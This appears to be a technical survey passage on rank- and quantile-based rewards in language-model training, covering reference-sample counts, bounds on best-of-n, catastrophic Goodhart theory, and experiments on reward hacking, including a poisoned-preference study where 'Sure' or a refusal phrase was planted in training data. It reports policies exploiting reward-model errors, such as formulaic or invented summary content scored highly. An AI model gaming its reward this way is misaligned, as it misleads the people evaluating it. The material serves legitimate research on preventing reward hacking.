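The 2025 experiments of Matrenok and colleagues suggest that the right number of reference samples, k, depends on the source of the training responses. They trained a Llama model with QRPO on Magpie-Air, a chat dataset, at several values of k, with three seeds per setting, and measured the average ArmoRM score on held-out prompts. In the off-policy arm, the starting model generated the training responses, while the offline arm used the dataset's own responses, which a stronger model had written.

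In the off-policy arm, the trained model improved steadily with more reference samples. In the offline arm, one or three samples were enough for nearly the best result.

Matrenok and colleagues explain this by the high rank of the training responses, since a stronger model's responses mostly outrank the base policy's. If a response has a true quantile of 0.99, a single reference sample will, 99% of the time, give an estimate of 1, and more samples usually change that estimate little. QRPO then pushes nearly every training response toward the same target, 1/β times its probability under the base policy (ten times at β = 0.1). Training is then close to ordinary fine-tuning on good answers with a limit on how much each answer's probability can rise, and the quality of the dataset matters more than the precision of the ranks.

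The true quantiles of responses from the base policy are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the signal that separates good responses from bad has a variance of 1/12. Estimating each quantile from k reference samples adds sampling error with an average variance of 1/(6k). This error therefore makes up 2/(k + 2) of the variance in rewards, which is 67% at k = 1, 40% at k = 3 and 9% at k = 20.

The results also depended on β. At β = 0.1, the off-policy arm overtook the offline arm with relatively few reference samples and kept its lead as k grew. At β = 0.003, the offline arm gave the highest scores in the experiment, and the off-policy arm needed many reference samples to come close.

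Part of the reason is that QRPO divides the quantile by β to set its target for the log-ratio. With 20 reference samples, one comparison more or less changes the quantile estimate by 0.05, which changes the target by 0.5 nats at β = 0.1 and by 17 nats at β = 0.003. Between these two values of β, the threshold above which QRPO makes a response more likely also rises from 0.77 to 0.983, and a few samples cannot locate a quantile that close to 1. The next table uses a calculation for a continuous base policy to show how many of the off-policy responses that QRPO would initially make more likely have a true quantile above the threshold.

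| Reference samples (k) | β = 0.1 | β = 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 3% |
| 3 | 65% | 7% |
| 20 | 83% | 31% |
| 100 | 91% | 68% |

At β = 0.003 with 20 samples, more than two thirds of the responses that training makes more likely should have been made less likely. Some of these errors cancel across prompts, but the calculation is consistent with the slow improvement in the off-policy arm.

Matrenok and colleagues caution against generalising from the setting where one reference sample suffices, which combines a very small β with high-quality outside data. This setting tends to give the best scores in research papers on narrow tasks, and it produced most of their own best models. But they argue that it would not be stable in a large training pipeline, which has to preserve many abilities at once. Their example is Llama 3, which Meta trained with DPO at β = 0.1 over several rounds, drawing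 new responses from the latest model each time. Under those conditions, more reference samples gave better results in their sweep.

A developer can also train on the extra samples. If the base policy generates ten responses to a prompt and the developer compares each with the other nine, the result is ten training examples with nine reference samples each. The count should exclude the response itself, because including it would raise its estimated quantile by (1 − q)/k on average. For their main comparison, Matrenok and colleagues used one reference sample on Magpie-Air and three on UltraFeedback, whose responses are weaker than those of the starting models. On UltraFeedback, most methods did best when trained on the starting model's own responses, and the Magpie-Air sweep suggests that QRPO gains from a larger k in that setting.

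### Calibration in advance with 100 samples

For the calibration step of InfAlign, Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 reference samples per prompt before training, scored them and sorted the scores. Finding the rank of a new response during training then takes about seven comparisons, so almost all of the computation goes into producing the sorted list. Their helpful-dialogue dataset has about 44,000 training examples, and calibrating each of them once would require 4.4 million responses. With 100 samples, the estimated cumulative distribution of rewards for any one prompt is within 0.14 of the true one with 95% probability.

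They compared this cost with that of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues published in 2024. GRPO also judges each response against others to the same prompt, by generating a group of responses during training and subtracting the group's average score from each response's score. The comparison used groups of 100 and only two passes over the data, so that both methods scored the same total number of responses.

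InfAlign and GRPO had similar trade-offs between KL divergence and the win rate of a single draw. With best-of-4 decoding, InfAlign with its exponential transform did better. The budgets were equal, so the advantage of calibrating in advance is that one fixed model can generate all the reference samples in a single batch, and training does not have to stop to generate large groups. However, the test restricted GRPO by using a fixed base policy to generate its groups, which normally come from the improving policy.

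### Costs by method

Using the same amount of generation compute as n grows does not keep accuracy constant, because that would require k to rise in proportion to n. Caching also saves compute only when prompts are revisited enough times, because generating 32 cached samples takes as much compute as generating J-BOND's two fresh samples on each of 16 visits to a prompt.

| Method and model | Reference samples per prompt | Cached or fresh | Generation cost as n grows | What the experiments measured |
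|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational best-of-n, GPT-2 film reviews | 200 in the main runs, 32 competitive | Cached | Constant at fixed k | Reward and win rate for several k at n = 10 |
| Variational best-of-n, 2.8-billion-parameter summarizer | 200, with a fitted curve | Cached | Constant at fixed k | Reward and win rate at one k, n = 100 |
| BOND, T5 on XSum | 16 | Not stated | Rises with n, because the imitation half of the loss needs the best of n draws | Distance from best-of-n at one k |
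| BOND with a learned quantile model, T5 on XSum | 1, plus training the predictor | Not stated | As for BOND | Close match to 16 counted samples at n = 8 |
| J-BOND, Gemma 2B and 7B | 2 | Fresh | Constant per step, with rounds growing as log n | Reward and KL divergence at one k |
| QRPO, 7- and 8-billion-parameter models | 1 or 3 for chat, 20 for code | Cached | Constant at fixed k (β takes the place of n) | Test reward for several k, with two sources of training responses |
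| InfAlign, PaLM 2 | 100 | Cached | Constant at fixed k | Win rates at one k, with an equal-budget comparison against GRPO |

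## What theory says about reward outliers under a rank-based reward

Replacing scores with ranks limits what training can gain from one extreme score. It does not protect against a flawed response that the reward model ranks first, because a rank transform keeps the order of the responses.

### Caps on the rise in a response's probability

Best-of-n sampling can return a response y only if at least one of the n draws produces it. Each draw produces y with probability π₀(y), so best-of-n returns y with probability at most n · π₀(y), whatever its score. The same bound applies to any group of responses, such as all those that contain a particular phrase. Sriraman and Block (2026) prove this bound in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* as a step towards the guarantees described below.

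The linear quantile reward has a similar cap. For a continuous base policy, its optimum multiplies the likelihood of the top response by

exp(1/β)/Z = 1/(β(1 − exp(−1/β))),

which is 1.58 at β = 1 and 10.0005 at β = 0.1. Once β is small, the cap is almost exactly 1/β.

Raw-reward training has no such cap. The optimal policy multiplies a response's base probability by exp(r/β)/Z, which grows exponentially with the score until the response takes up nearly all the probability. The table covers one outlier that the base policy writes once in a million draws, with all other responses' scores normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Without the outlier, either value of β would move the policy by 1.3 nats.

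| Outlier's score | Its probability, raw reward at β = 0.62 | Its probability, linear quantile reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| 8 | 9.9% | 0.001% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.001% |
| 12 | 98.6% | 0.001% |

In the last row, the KL divergence exceeds 13 nats, so a developer who monitors it would notice and could raise β. But even if β is high enough to bring the divergence back to 1.3 nats, an outlier with an extreme enough score still gets a probability of 12%.

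### A limit on the KL divergence

A reward with a maximum also limits how far a policy can profitably move. The base policy's average quantile is 0.5, its KL divergence from itself is zero, and no policy has an average quantile above 1. If a policy π does better than the base policy on the objective, then

(average quantile of π) − β · KL(π‖π₀) > 0.5,

so β · KL(π‖π₀) is less than 0.5, and the divergence is less than 1/(2β). With the log-quantile reward, the base policy averages −1 and no policy averages more than 0, so the limit is 1/β, or n − 1 nats. Raw scores give no comparable limit unless the developer knows the highest score that the reward model can produce.

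These limits are loose. At β = 0.1, the limit for the linear quantile reward is 5 nats, but its optimum is only 1.3 nats from the base policy. At β = 0.003, which gave Matrenok and colleagues the highest scores in their experiment on reference samples, the limit is 167 nats and has no practical effect.

### No extra reward above the top of the range

Every response that scores above the base policy's whole range has a quantile of 1, so a policy that has found one gains nothing by finding another with a higher score. In the example above, the raw-reward optimum without the outlier has an average score of 1.6. An outlier that scores 10 beats this average by 8.4 points. Since the penalty is β per nat, that lead offsets the penalty on 13.5 nats of extra log-probability. Under the linear quantile reward, the average quantile is 0.9, so an outlier leads by at most 0.1, which offsets the penalty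 on one nat.

Responses with the maximum quantile all get the same reward, so only the KL penalty distinguishes them, and it favours those that the base policy was already more likely to write. When the quantile is estimated from k reference samples, the reward levels off sooner, at the highest sample score.

### Errors at the bottom of the ranking

The log-quantile reward has a maximum of 0 but no minimum, so a low rank alone can cost a response almost all its probability.

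At β = 0.1 (best-of-11), the log-quantile reward reduces the probability of an answer at quantile 0.1 by a factor of about 900 million, while the linear quantile reward reduces it by a factor of about 800. The logarithm therefore suppresses bad responses more strongly, but it does the same to good responses that the reward model wrongly ranks low.

### A flaw that ranks first

Suppose 1% of the base policy's responses to a prompt have a flaw, such as an invented citation, and the reward model scores all of these above every other response. Best-of-n then returns a flawed response if any of the n draws is flawed, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table compares this with raw-reward training at the same KL divergence, for two distributions of scores.

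| n | n-fold cap | Best-of-n | Raw reward, normally distributed scores | Raw reward, flawed responses far ahead of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 3.9% | 11.5% | 26% |
| 16 | 16% | 14.9% | 34% | 55% |
| 100 | 100% | 63.4% | 64% | 87% |

At n = 4 and n = 16, best-of-n returns the flaw less than half as often as raw-reward training does, even when the scores contain no outliers. At n = 100, this advantage disappears when the scores are normally distributed. Best-of-n also comes close to its cap at small n, so the cap roughly describes what happens to a top-ranked flaw, not only the worst case.

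With the linear quantile reward, the share of flawed responses is about 1 − exp(−0.01/β), which is 9.5% at β = 0.1, 63% at β = 0.01, and 96% at β = 0.003.

Because ranking ignores how small a lead is, it can also amplify a flaw more than training on the raw reward does. If half of the base policy's responses score almost as high as the flawed ones, raw-reward training can at most roughly double the share of flawed responses, to 2%, while best-of-16 returns one 14.9% of the time.

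The cap is relative to the base policy, so it protects least against faults the base policy already has. If 10% of the base policy's responses flatter the user and the reward model ranks them above all others, best-of-16 returns a flattering response 81% of the time.

### Heavy-tailed errors under a KL penalty

In a more general analysis, the score U is the sum of true quality V and an error X. How V changes as training or selection raises U depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for lognormal distributions and power laws. A normal distribution is light-tailed.

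Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution of scores with a finite mean, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A KL penalty therefore cannot limit the average score. They pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c/t, for a constant c. These responses add at least about c to the average, because each scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which their probability rises. With a heavy tail, this factor grows slowly enough with t that the KL divergence approaches zero.

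For example, suppose a share 1/x³ of the base policy's responses score above x for every x ≥ 1, so the average score is 1.5. Raising the total probability of responses above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% increases the average to 16.5, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Raising the total probability of responses above one million to one in 100,000 gives the same average with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If the scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same 15-point gain would require a divergence of 112.5 nats.

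Such a policy gets its average reward entirely from rare responses with enormous errors, and otherwise responds like the base policy. If true quality is light-tailed, its average hardly changes at such a small divergence. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which optimization does not improve true quality.

By contrast, if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and true quality has no upper limit, average true quality under the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero.

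A rank transform prevents the failure under a KL penalty, because a quantile cannot exceed 1. In the example with a 1% share of extreme responses, the average quantile rises by at most half a percentage point, however high those responses score. More generally, since the base policy's quantiles are evenly spread between 0 and 1, no policy with divergence KL from the base policy can have an average quantile above 0.5 + √(KL/6). This limit is 0.66 at 0.15 nats and 0.507 at 0.0003 nats. The log-quantile reward also has a maximum, and its possible gain likewise shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

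Ranking also guarantees that an optimum exists. With a heavy-tailed score, the average of exp(r/β) is infinite at every penalty strength β, so the raw-reward objective has no best policy. The average is finite for a real language model because its texts have limited length, but the few highest-scoring texts would dominate it. Under a rank-based reward, the average at a given β has the same finite value for every distribution of scores without ties.

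Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. The reward of each response should be bounded, not just the average. They consider training that maximizes a bounded function of the average score, such as a sigmoid, with a KL penalty. A few enormous scores can then raise the average until the function is near its maximum, with almost no divergence, so near-optimal policies gain almost no true quality. A quantile transform bounds the reward of each response before averaging, so a rare response can add no more than its own frequency to the average.

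If the true reward is heavy-tailed, as a trader's profits are, bounding it or replacing it with ranks removes the incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses. Designers of game-playing systems have clipped score changes to the range from −1 to 1 without much harm, but in those systems the score was already a stand-in for the real aim.

### Why selection by rank does not escape heavy tails

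*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies a simpler kind of optimization, in which a selector accepts only responses whose score, the sum of quality and error, exceeds a threshold t. If quality and error are normally distributed, each further step above the mean is much rarer than the last. For example, fewer than 1% of values at least four standard deviations above the mean are above five. A high score therefore usually combines fairly high quality with a fairly large error. With heavy tails, values somewhat more extreme than an already extreme one are not much rarer, so a high score usually comes almost entirely from either quality or error. If the error has the heavier tail, it supplies nearly all of the score.

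*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical sequel, proves the result that the 2024 paper later restates. Suppose error and quality are independent, the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and the tail of quality is lighter than that of the error by more than a linear factor. Then, as t rises, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to the average of all responses. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, their average quality grows without limit.

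Ranking the scores does not prevent this failure, because threshold selection depends only on their order. Best-of-n sampling is threshold selection with a random threshold. Given the runner-up's score, the winner is a base-policy response that scores above it. As n grows, the runner-up's score rises, and under the theorem's conditions the winner's average quality falls back to that of the base policy. The same holds for the linear quantile reward as β approaches zero, since any policy that favours higher ranks is a mixture of threshold selections.

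A simple case shows how quality changes with n. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that 1% of responses, regardless of quality, have positive errors so large and varied that the errors alone decide which of these responses wins. The rest have no error.

| n | Average quality of the winner, in standard deviations above the base policy |
|---|---|
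| 4 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 1.50 |
| 23 | 1.53 (the peak) |
| 100 | 0.92 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |

Ranking does not move this peak, because the peak depends on how often large errors occur, not on how large they are. In this example, the only protection against these errors under best-of-n is to keep n moderate.

If errors are independent of quality, responses whose quality and error sum to more than a threshold are on average no worse than the base policy's, because for any fixed error the threshold excludes only the lowest-quality responses. The sequel includes this proof as an exercise.

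### Errors that depend on quality

The guarantees for light tails require a reward model's error to be independent of true quality, which is hard to defend. A review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objects that a measure usually works in ordinary conditions and fails in unusual ones. For instance, an expert can judge ordinary research proposals well but not one written to manipulate the expert, so the expert's errors do not behave like independent noise.

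The result can fail if independence is replaced by a weaker assumption, such as that the error averages zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same discussion, quality has a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. A score above 6 can come from a quality above 6, which occurs once in a billion responses, or from a mediocre response with a large error, which occurs about once in 800, so selecting for high scores produces mediocre responses. Their average quality is about 0.4 at a threshold of 6 and approaches 1 as the threshold rises, because the mediocre responses with a quality near 1 need the smallest errors to pass. Kwa and colleagues repeat the example but overlook this effect and give the limit as zero. If the errors had the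 same spread at every level of quality, the average would grow without limit, so making the error smaller for the best responses limits what selection can gain.

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* also describes a case in which selecting responses by an unbiased evaluator's scores gives worse results than choosing at random. If terrible responses have enormous scoring errors, equally likely to be positive or negative, the highest scores go to terrible responses with positive errors. Converting the scores to ranks doesn't change the outcome in either example.

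Evidence from real reward models suggests that dependence matters more than heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts looked approximately normal. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed.

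They also searched for the token sequences that Starling scores highest. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, and its log-probability under the Llama model was about −1,340. A policy that used it in 1% of its responses would gain only about 0.02 points in average score, and its KL divergence from the Llama model would rise by about 13 nats. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it can't rule out much higher scores.

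If these results are typical, rank transforms guard against a failure that these reward models do not seem to have. Yet Gao and colleagues did observe overoptimization: optimizing against their proxy reward models lowered true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and quality were not independent, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also consider whether the reward models at OpenAI, where Gao and colleagues worked, had heavy-tailed errors while the open models did not.

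The cap on probability ratios does give best-of-n an advantage over a KL limit. A comment on the 2023 post cites a result Cassidy Laidlaw published in 2025. If score and true reward have some minimum correlation under the base policy, then limiting the chi-squared divergence limits the gap between the average score and the average true reward. The chi-squared divergence is the average over base-policy responses of the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. For best-of-n it is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or 7.3 at n = 16. Under a KL limit, the chi-squared divergence can be arbitrarily large even when the KL divergence is small.

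### Guarantees from pairwise accuracy

If only the order of scores matters, the natural measure of a reward model's error is how often it gets the order wrong. Sriraman and Block define the pairwise error ε as the probability that the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two random base-policy responses is better. A tie in only one ranking counts as half a disagreement. Rescaling the reward model does not change ε.

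Since best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, it can make these disagreements at most n times as frequent. So

|true win rate − win rate according to the reward model| ≤ n · ε.

Sriraman and Block extend this to any policy π and any M ≥ 1. The gap is at most M · ε plus the excess mass, which is the total amount by which π's response probabilities exceed M times their base-policy probabilities.

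In the earlier example, the 1% of responses with a flaw are ranked at the top. Suppose they are actually worse than all the others. The reward model then misranks a pair whenever exactly one of the two responses has the flaw, so ε is 1.98%.

| n | Win rate according to the reward model | True win rate | True win rate that the bound guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0% | 77.1% | 72.1% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 80.3% | 62.4% |
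| 100 | 99.0% | 36.6% | none |

The true win rate peaks at 82.4%, around n = 9, and at n = 100 the trained policy would lose to the base policy more often than it wins. The win rate measured by the reward model keeps rising throughout.

The bound is informative only for very accurate reward models. It guarantees a true win rate above 50% only if ε is below (n − 1)/(2n(n + 1)), which is 8.3% at n = 2, 7.5% at n = 4, 2.8% at n = 16 and 0.5% at n = 100. The large judge model that Balashankar and colleagues used disagreed with human preferences on about 23% of pairs. Some of this disagreement arises because people differ from each other, so the model's error against a settled preference may be smaller, but it would have to be about a third of that figure for the guarantee to apply even at n = 2.

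Sriraman and Block then compare best-of-n with an arbitrary better policy π*. Up to a constant factor, the true win rate of best-of-n falls short of that of π* by at most

n · ε · log(1/ε) + (excess mass of π* beyond n/log(1/ε) times the base policy).

The first part grows with n because selection picks up more of the reward model's mistakes. The second part shrinks because more draws make best-of-n more likely to find the responses that π* favors.

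They also prove that no other way of selecting from base-policy samples can do much better in the worst case. For any selection method, at least half of the base policy's probability lies on responses that the method makes at most twice as likely. The proof picks a small set A of these responses, with a base probability of at most ε, and sets the true reward to 1 on A and 0 elsewhere. The learned reward model gives every response the same score, so it contains no information about A, yet its pairwise error is at most ε. A comparison policy that makes A more likely by a factor of M then beats the method by roughly M · ε/2. With ε = 1% and M = 20, the comparison policy gives A a probability of 20% and the method gives it at most 2%, a difference of at least 9 points in win rate.

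Given this lower bound, best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor if the developer chooses n well. The proof uses a hard case in which the reward model misses something valuable. That case does not involve an outlier, so the result gives no reason to expect best-of-n to resist outliers better than another selection rule.

Sriraman and Block note that best-of-n is still open to reward hacking when n is too large. Their remedy is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M, so that no response becomes much more than M times as likely, however large N is. The reward hacking term in the guarantee is then M · ε, which does not grow with N. In the example with the 1% flaw, picking at random from the best 25 of 100 draws returns a flawed response about 4% of the time, compared with 63.4% for best-of-100.

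These guarantees all concern win rates, which count every loss equally, however severe. Sriraman and Block prove that no such guarantee is possible for the average true reward. In their construction, the pairwise error ε approaches zero while the loss in average true reward can be arbitrarily large. The reward model gives the same top score to a group of responses, of which a small part is worthless and the rest extremely valuable, and any selection method can end up picking the worthless ones. A rare response that does serious harm therefore adds no more to ε than any other misranked response.

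### Where trained policies depart from the theory

The caps apply to the exact optimum, and a trained policy can exceed them even if it is close to that optimum in KL divergence. For example, a policy could follow the best-of-4 distribution in 99% of its responses and, in the other 1%, repeat a text that the base policy writes once in a billion draws. This policy is only 0.14 nats from the target, yet it makes that text ten million times as likely as under the base policy. By the excess-mass bound, this adds at most one percentage point to the gap between true and measured win rate, which is a small effect unless the repeated text is dangerous.

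The KL penalty works against such a policy. Once a response's probability exceeds the cap, the penalty outweighs the reward, and a policy-gradient update lowers the probability again. This correction applies only to responses that the algorithm samples. A method that trains on a fixed dataset applies the cap only to responses in that dataset. Matrenok and colleagues describe how methods that train on pairs often lower the probabilities of both responses, which shifts probability to texts outside the data. They argue that QRPO's fixed target for each response prevents this shift, but its loss also has no term for texts outside the data.

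A trained policy can learn to write texts that the base policy almost never writes, and the theory is weakest for these texts. The pairwise error measures mistakes only on typical base-policy responses. A reward model with a 2% error on typical responses may still misjudge most unusual ones, and an unusual text's quantile is computed from its unreliable score.

The caps multiply when each round of training uses the previous policy as its base, so m rounds of best-of-n can make a response up to nᵐ times as likely. The flaw that starts in 1% of responses appears in 3.9% after one round of best-of-4, 14.9% after two, 47% after three and more than 99.99% after five. The linear quantile reward at β = 0.1 allows a response to become up to ten times as likely in one round and a hundred times as likely in two.

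Changing the base policy also raises the top of the range, which restores the incentive to score higher. A response at the 96th percentile of the original policy has a log-quantile reward of −0.04 in the first round. After one round of best-of-16, the same response is at the median, so its reward drops to −0.69 and a higher score can again raise the reward substantially. J-BOND's anchor moves after every training step, so its range has no fixed top.

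The reward model's accuracy can fall between rounds even if the model does not change. In the example, it misjudges 2% of response pairs from the base policy. Best-of-16 raises the share of flawed responses to 14.9%, and the reward model then misjudges 25% of pairs from the new policy. A developer who measures accuracy only on the original base policy would miss this drop.

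## Experiments on whether rank-based rewards reduce reward hacking

Reward hacking raises the training score without raising quality, so the training score can't be used to detect it. A test needs two policies trained with the same algorithm, reward model and prompts, differing only in whether the reward is the raw score or its rank. Something other than the training reward model has to judge the responses. The policies should also be compared at equal KL divergence from the base policy, because a policy that has moved further has had more opportunity to exploit the reward model's errors.

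A test of reward hacking also has to optimize far enough. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose for some time before it fell. Comparing two rewards before that peak shows how efficiently each improves quality, and only comparing them after it shows how well each withstands hacking.

The same experiments show that selecting by rank does not prevent overoptimization. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, yet its gold score fell once n was large enough. Training on ranks might still cause less overoptimization than training on raw scores. Five comparisons are relevant to this question, but none meets every condition.

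| Comparison | Same algorithm for ranks and raw scores | Judge other than the training reward model | Compared at equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balashankar and colleagues, dialogue and summaries | Yes | Yes, a larger model | Yes |
| Amini and colleagues, summaries | Yes | Yes, a larger model | No |
| Amini and colleagues, film reviews | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sessa and colleagues, Gemma 7B | No | No | Yes |
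| Matrenok and colleagues, chat | No | Yes, an outside benchmark | No |

### Raw and calibrated scores in InfAlign

Balashankar and colleagues came closest to a full test. They ran proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm, on raw scores and on the linear quantile reward. The base policy and the reward model both started from PaLM 2 S, and the larger PaLM 2 M served as judge. The tasks were helpful dialogue, dialogue about harmful requests, and summaries of Reddit posts.

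As reported earlier, the linear quantile reward beat existing methods, including PPO on raw scores, on both dialogue datasets and matched them on summarization. Balashankar and colleagues attribute the gains to calibration, which they say makes the reward more robust and may help mitigate reward hacking.

The results appear as curves, and the text gives no number for the gap between the two PPO runs. The 3% to 8% gains quoted earlier don't measure this gap, because they compare the exponential transforms with the best existing method under best-of-4 or worst-of-4 decoding. Most of the existing methods also ignore the size of score differences, since BOND and BoNBoN use only the order of the scores and IPO trains on preferences.

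Calibration removes the offsets between prompts, evens out their scales and limits the influence of extreme scores, but only the last directly protects against outliers. GRPO subtracts the group average, which removes the offset but keeps the distances between responses, and its single-draw results were similar to InfAlign's. If centring the scores is enough to reach the same result, the gain over plain PPO may have little to do with ranking.

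Another difficulty is that both PPO runs used β values from 0.01 to 0.09. At these values, the optimum for the linear quantile reward is between 1.4 and 3.6 nats from the base policy. For raw scores with a standard deviation of 1, it is between 62 and 5,000 nats away, which no ordinary run would reach. Comparing the runs at equal KL divergence may therefore compare a policy near its optimum with one still far from its own. Choosing β separately for the raw scores would have given a fairer control.

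The judge is wrong on about 23% of pairs. If these errors were independent of everything else, they would only shrink the measured differences between policies, to about 54% of their true size, so a measured gain of 3 points would correspond to a true gain of 5.6.

Errors that the judge shares with the reward model are more serious, because they make hacking look like improvement. Suppose 5% of a policy's responses exploit such an error and would lose every comparison if a careful human were judging. If the judge counts them all as wins, it overstates the policy's win rate by 5 points, which is as large as most of the gains in the paper. Shared errors are likely here, since both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same preference datasets.

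The published curves show the judged win rate but not the training reward. Plotting the two together would help show whether the quantile transform reduces reward hacking, as would using a judge from another model family. If the raw-score policy kept gaining reward while its judged win rate fell, and the quantile policy did not show the same pattern, that would be direct evidence that it does.

### Poisoned preference data

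In an appendix to the same paper titled "Calibration Reduces Reward Hacking", Balashankar and colleagues describe an experiment in which they deliberately corrupted the reward model's training data. They added "Sure" to the start of the preferred responses in the helpfulness data, and "Sorry, I can't help you with that" in the harmlessness data. A reward model trained on this data can learn to score the phrase instead of the answer.

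They tested the reward models on pairs in which the worse response began with the phrase, so a model that relied on the phrase would pick the wrong response. Calibrated reward models remained more accurate than uncalibrated ones, though the text does not give the figures.

This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's mathematics. Accuracy on a pair depends only on which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher. Calibration preserves that order (Lemma 2 of the paper), so an exact quantile cannot correct a wrong choice, and the improvement must come from something else in the procedure.

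Ties are one possible explanation. With 100 reference samples, two responses get the same estimated quantile whenever no sample scores between them. If a tie counts as half a correct answer, ties pull accuracy towards 50%, which raises it for a model that is below that level. For example, a reward model that gets 30% of the poisoned pairs right would rise to 34%, without getting any better at judging quality, if a fifth of its right choices and a fifth of its wrong choices became ties.

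The calibrated model may also have been a different network. The setup description mentions training "uncalibrated and calibrated reward models" on the preference data, which could mean that the researchers fitted a second model to the calibrated scores. A second model can order responses differently from the first. Its higher accuracy would then come from retraining on quantiles, and counting reference samples during policy training would not produce the same gain.

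It is also unclear whether the harmlessness experiments used a rank-based reward in the sense of this method. The paper credits the gain to "calibration based on the median rewards per-prompt". If this means subtracting each prompt's median score, the reward was not rank-based, because subtraction removes the prompt's offset but leaves the raw distances between scores intact.

The experiment measures a reward model's accuracy but does not train a policy on it, so it does not test for reward hacking. Hacking happens when a policy learns to produce more of the responses that the reward model overrates. The previous section's formulas suggest that if 5% of the base policy's responses began with "Sure" and the poisoned model ranked them all first, best-of-16 would raise that share from 5% to 56%, and the linear quantile reward at β = 0.1 would raise it to 39%.

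The poisoned reward models would suit a proper test because the experimenter knows exactly which error they contain. Researchers could train one policy on the raw scores and another on the quantiles, stop both at the same KL divergence, and count how often each uses the phrase. A reward model trained on the clean data could score the rest of the answer.

Even then, adding a phrase would test only one kind of error. In their review of related work, Balashankar and colleagues attribute spurious correlations to incomplete training data. They list separate data splits and ensembles of reward models as the usual remedies, and present these as additions to their method. Ranking acts on the scores after the reward model has learned the wrong feature.

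### Summaries judged by a larger reward model

Amini and colleagues also used the same algorithm, PPO, for both rewards. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, using raw scores as the reward in one set of runs and the log-quantile in the other. They used a 2.8-billion-parameter reward model for the training scores and a 6.9-billion-parameter one only for evaluation.

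They drew summaries at four sampling temperatures, with three random seeds each. A lower temperature makes a model favour more likely words. At temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, the rank-based policy had a significantly higher win rate against the base policy than the policy trained on raw scores did, and a higher average score from the judge. At 0.75 and 1, the two policies had similar win rates.

At lower temperatures, a policy does more of what it has learned to do most often, so any high-reward trick reinforced by training on raw scores would be most visible there. The result is therefore equally consistent with less hacking under the log-quantile reward and with the two policies having moved different distances from the base policy. Amini and colleagues did not report KL divergences for this experiment.

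The settings for the two objectives may not match. The paper's text pairs n = 100 with an "equivalent" β of 0.05 for raw scores. But under the paper's formula, n = 1/β + 1, a β of 0.05 corresponds to n = 21, and the formula holds only when the reward is the log-quantile. The hyperparameter list also gives β as 0.05 for both objectives. Depending on which value the runs used, the rank-based target was either 3.6 nats (n = 100) or 2.1 nats (n = 21) from the base policy.

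If the reward model's scores had a standard deviation of 1, the optimum for raw scores at β = 0.05 would be 200 nats from the base policy. Training lasted only 10,000 episodes, or about 310 batches of 32, so the policy would have stopped well short of that. Where it stopped is unknown. It could have been too close to the base policy to have gained much, or already past the point where quality starts to fall.

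The sample outputs show signs of both problems, though they concern a single post, in which a woman asks how she and her boyfriend can escape a dull routine. At temperatures 0.25 and 0.5, the policy trained on raw scores opened its summaries with "In need of inspiration" and closed them with "Any ideas welcome!", which looks like a learned formula. Neither summary mentions the boyfriend. The judge gave them only 4.88 and 4.59, respectively, compared with 5.83 for the base policy at temperature 0.25.

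The other example is evidence against the judge's reliability. Best-of-100 sampling at temperature 0.25 returned a summary that breaks off mid-sentence and says the couple spend their time "having sex", which the post never mentions. This summary ranked first among the hundred samples, and the larger model still scored it 7.14, well above the base policy's accurate one-line summary. A reader who saw only these scores would think the summary with the invented detail was better.

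Both reward models come from the same open-source series and target the same summarization data, so it isn't surprising that the larger one misses some of the smaller one's mistakes. Amini and colleagues also tested on posts from forums the policy had not seen in training and mostly found no significant difference, which shows that the policies generalize to new topics. But the new posts came from the dataset the reward models were trained on, so they did not test the judge outside its training distribution.

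The group's film-review experiment reported KL divergences, but it used the same classifier for the rewards and the final scores. The log-quantile objective's advantage there, described earlier, therefore does not show whether it reduced reward hacking.

### J-BOND against REINFORCE

Sessa and colleagues conjectured that log-quantile rewards resist hacking. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, they compared J-BOND with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, which they ran on raw scores at four values of β. J-BOND reached a higher reward than all four REINFORCE runs at the same KL divergence. They measured reward with the same model that both methods were optimizing, so the comparison does not test the conjecture. Scoring the saved policies with a second reward model would have shown whether quality had also risen, without any new training.

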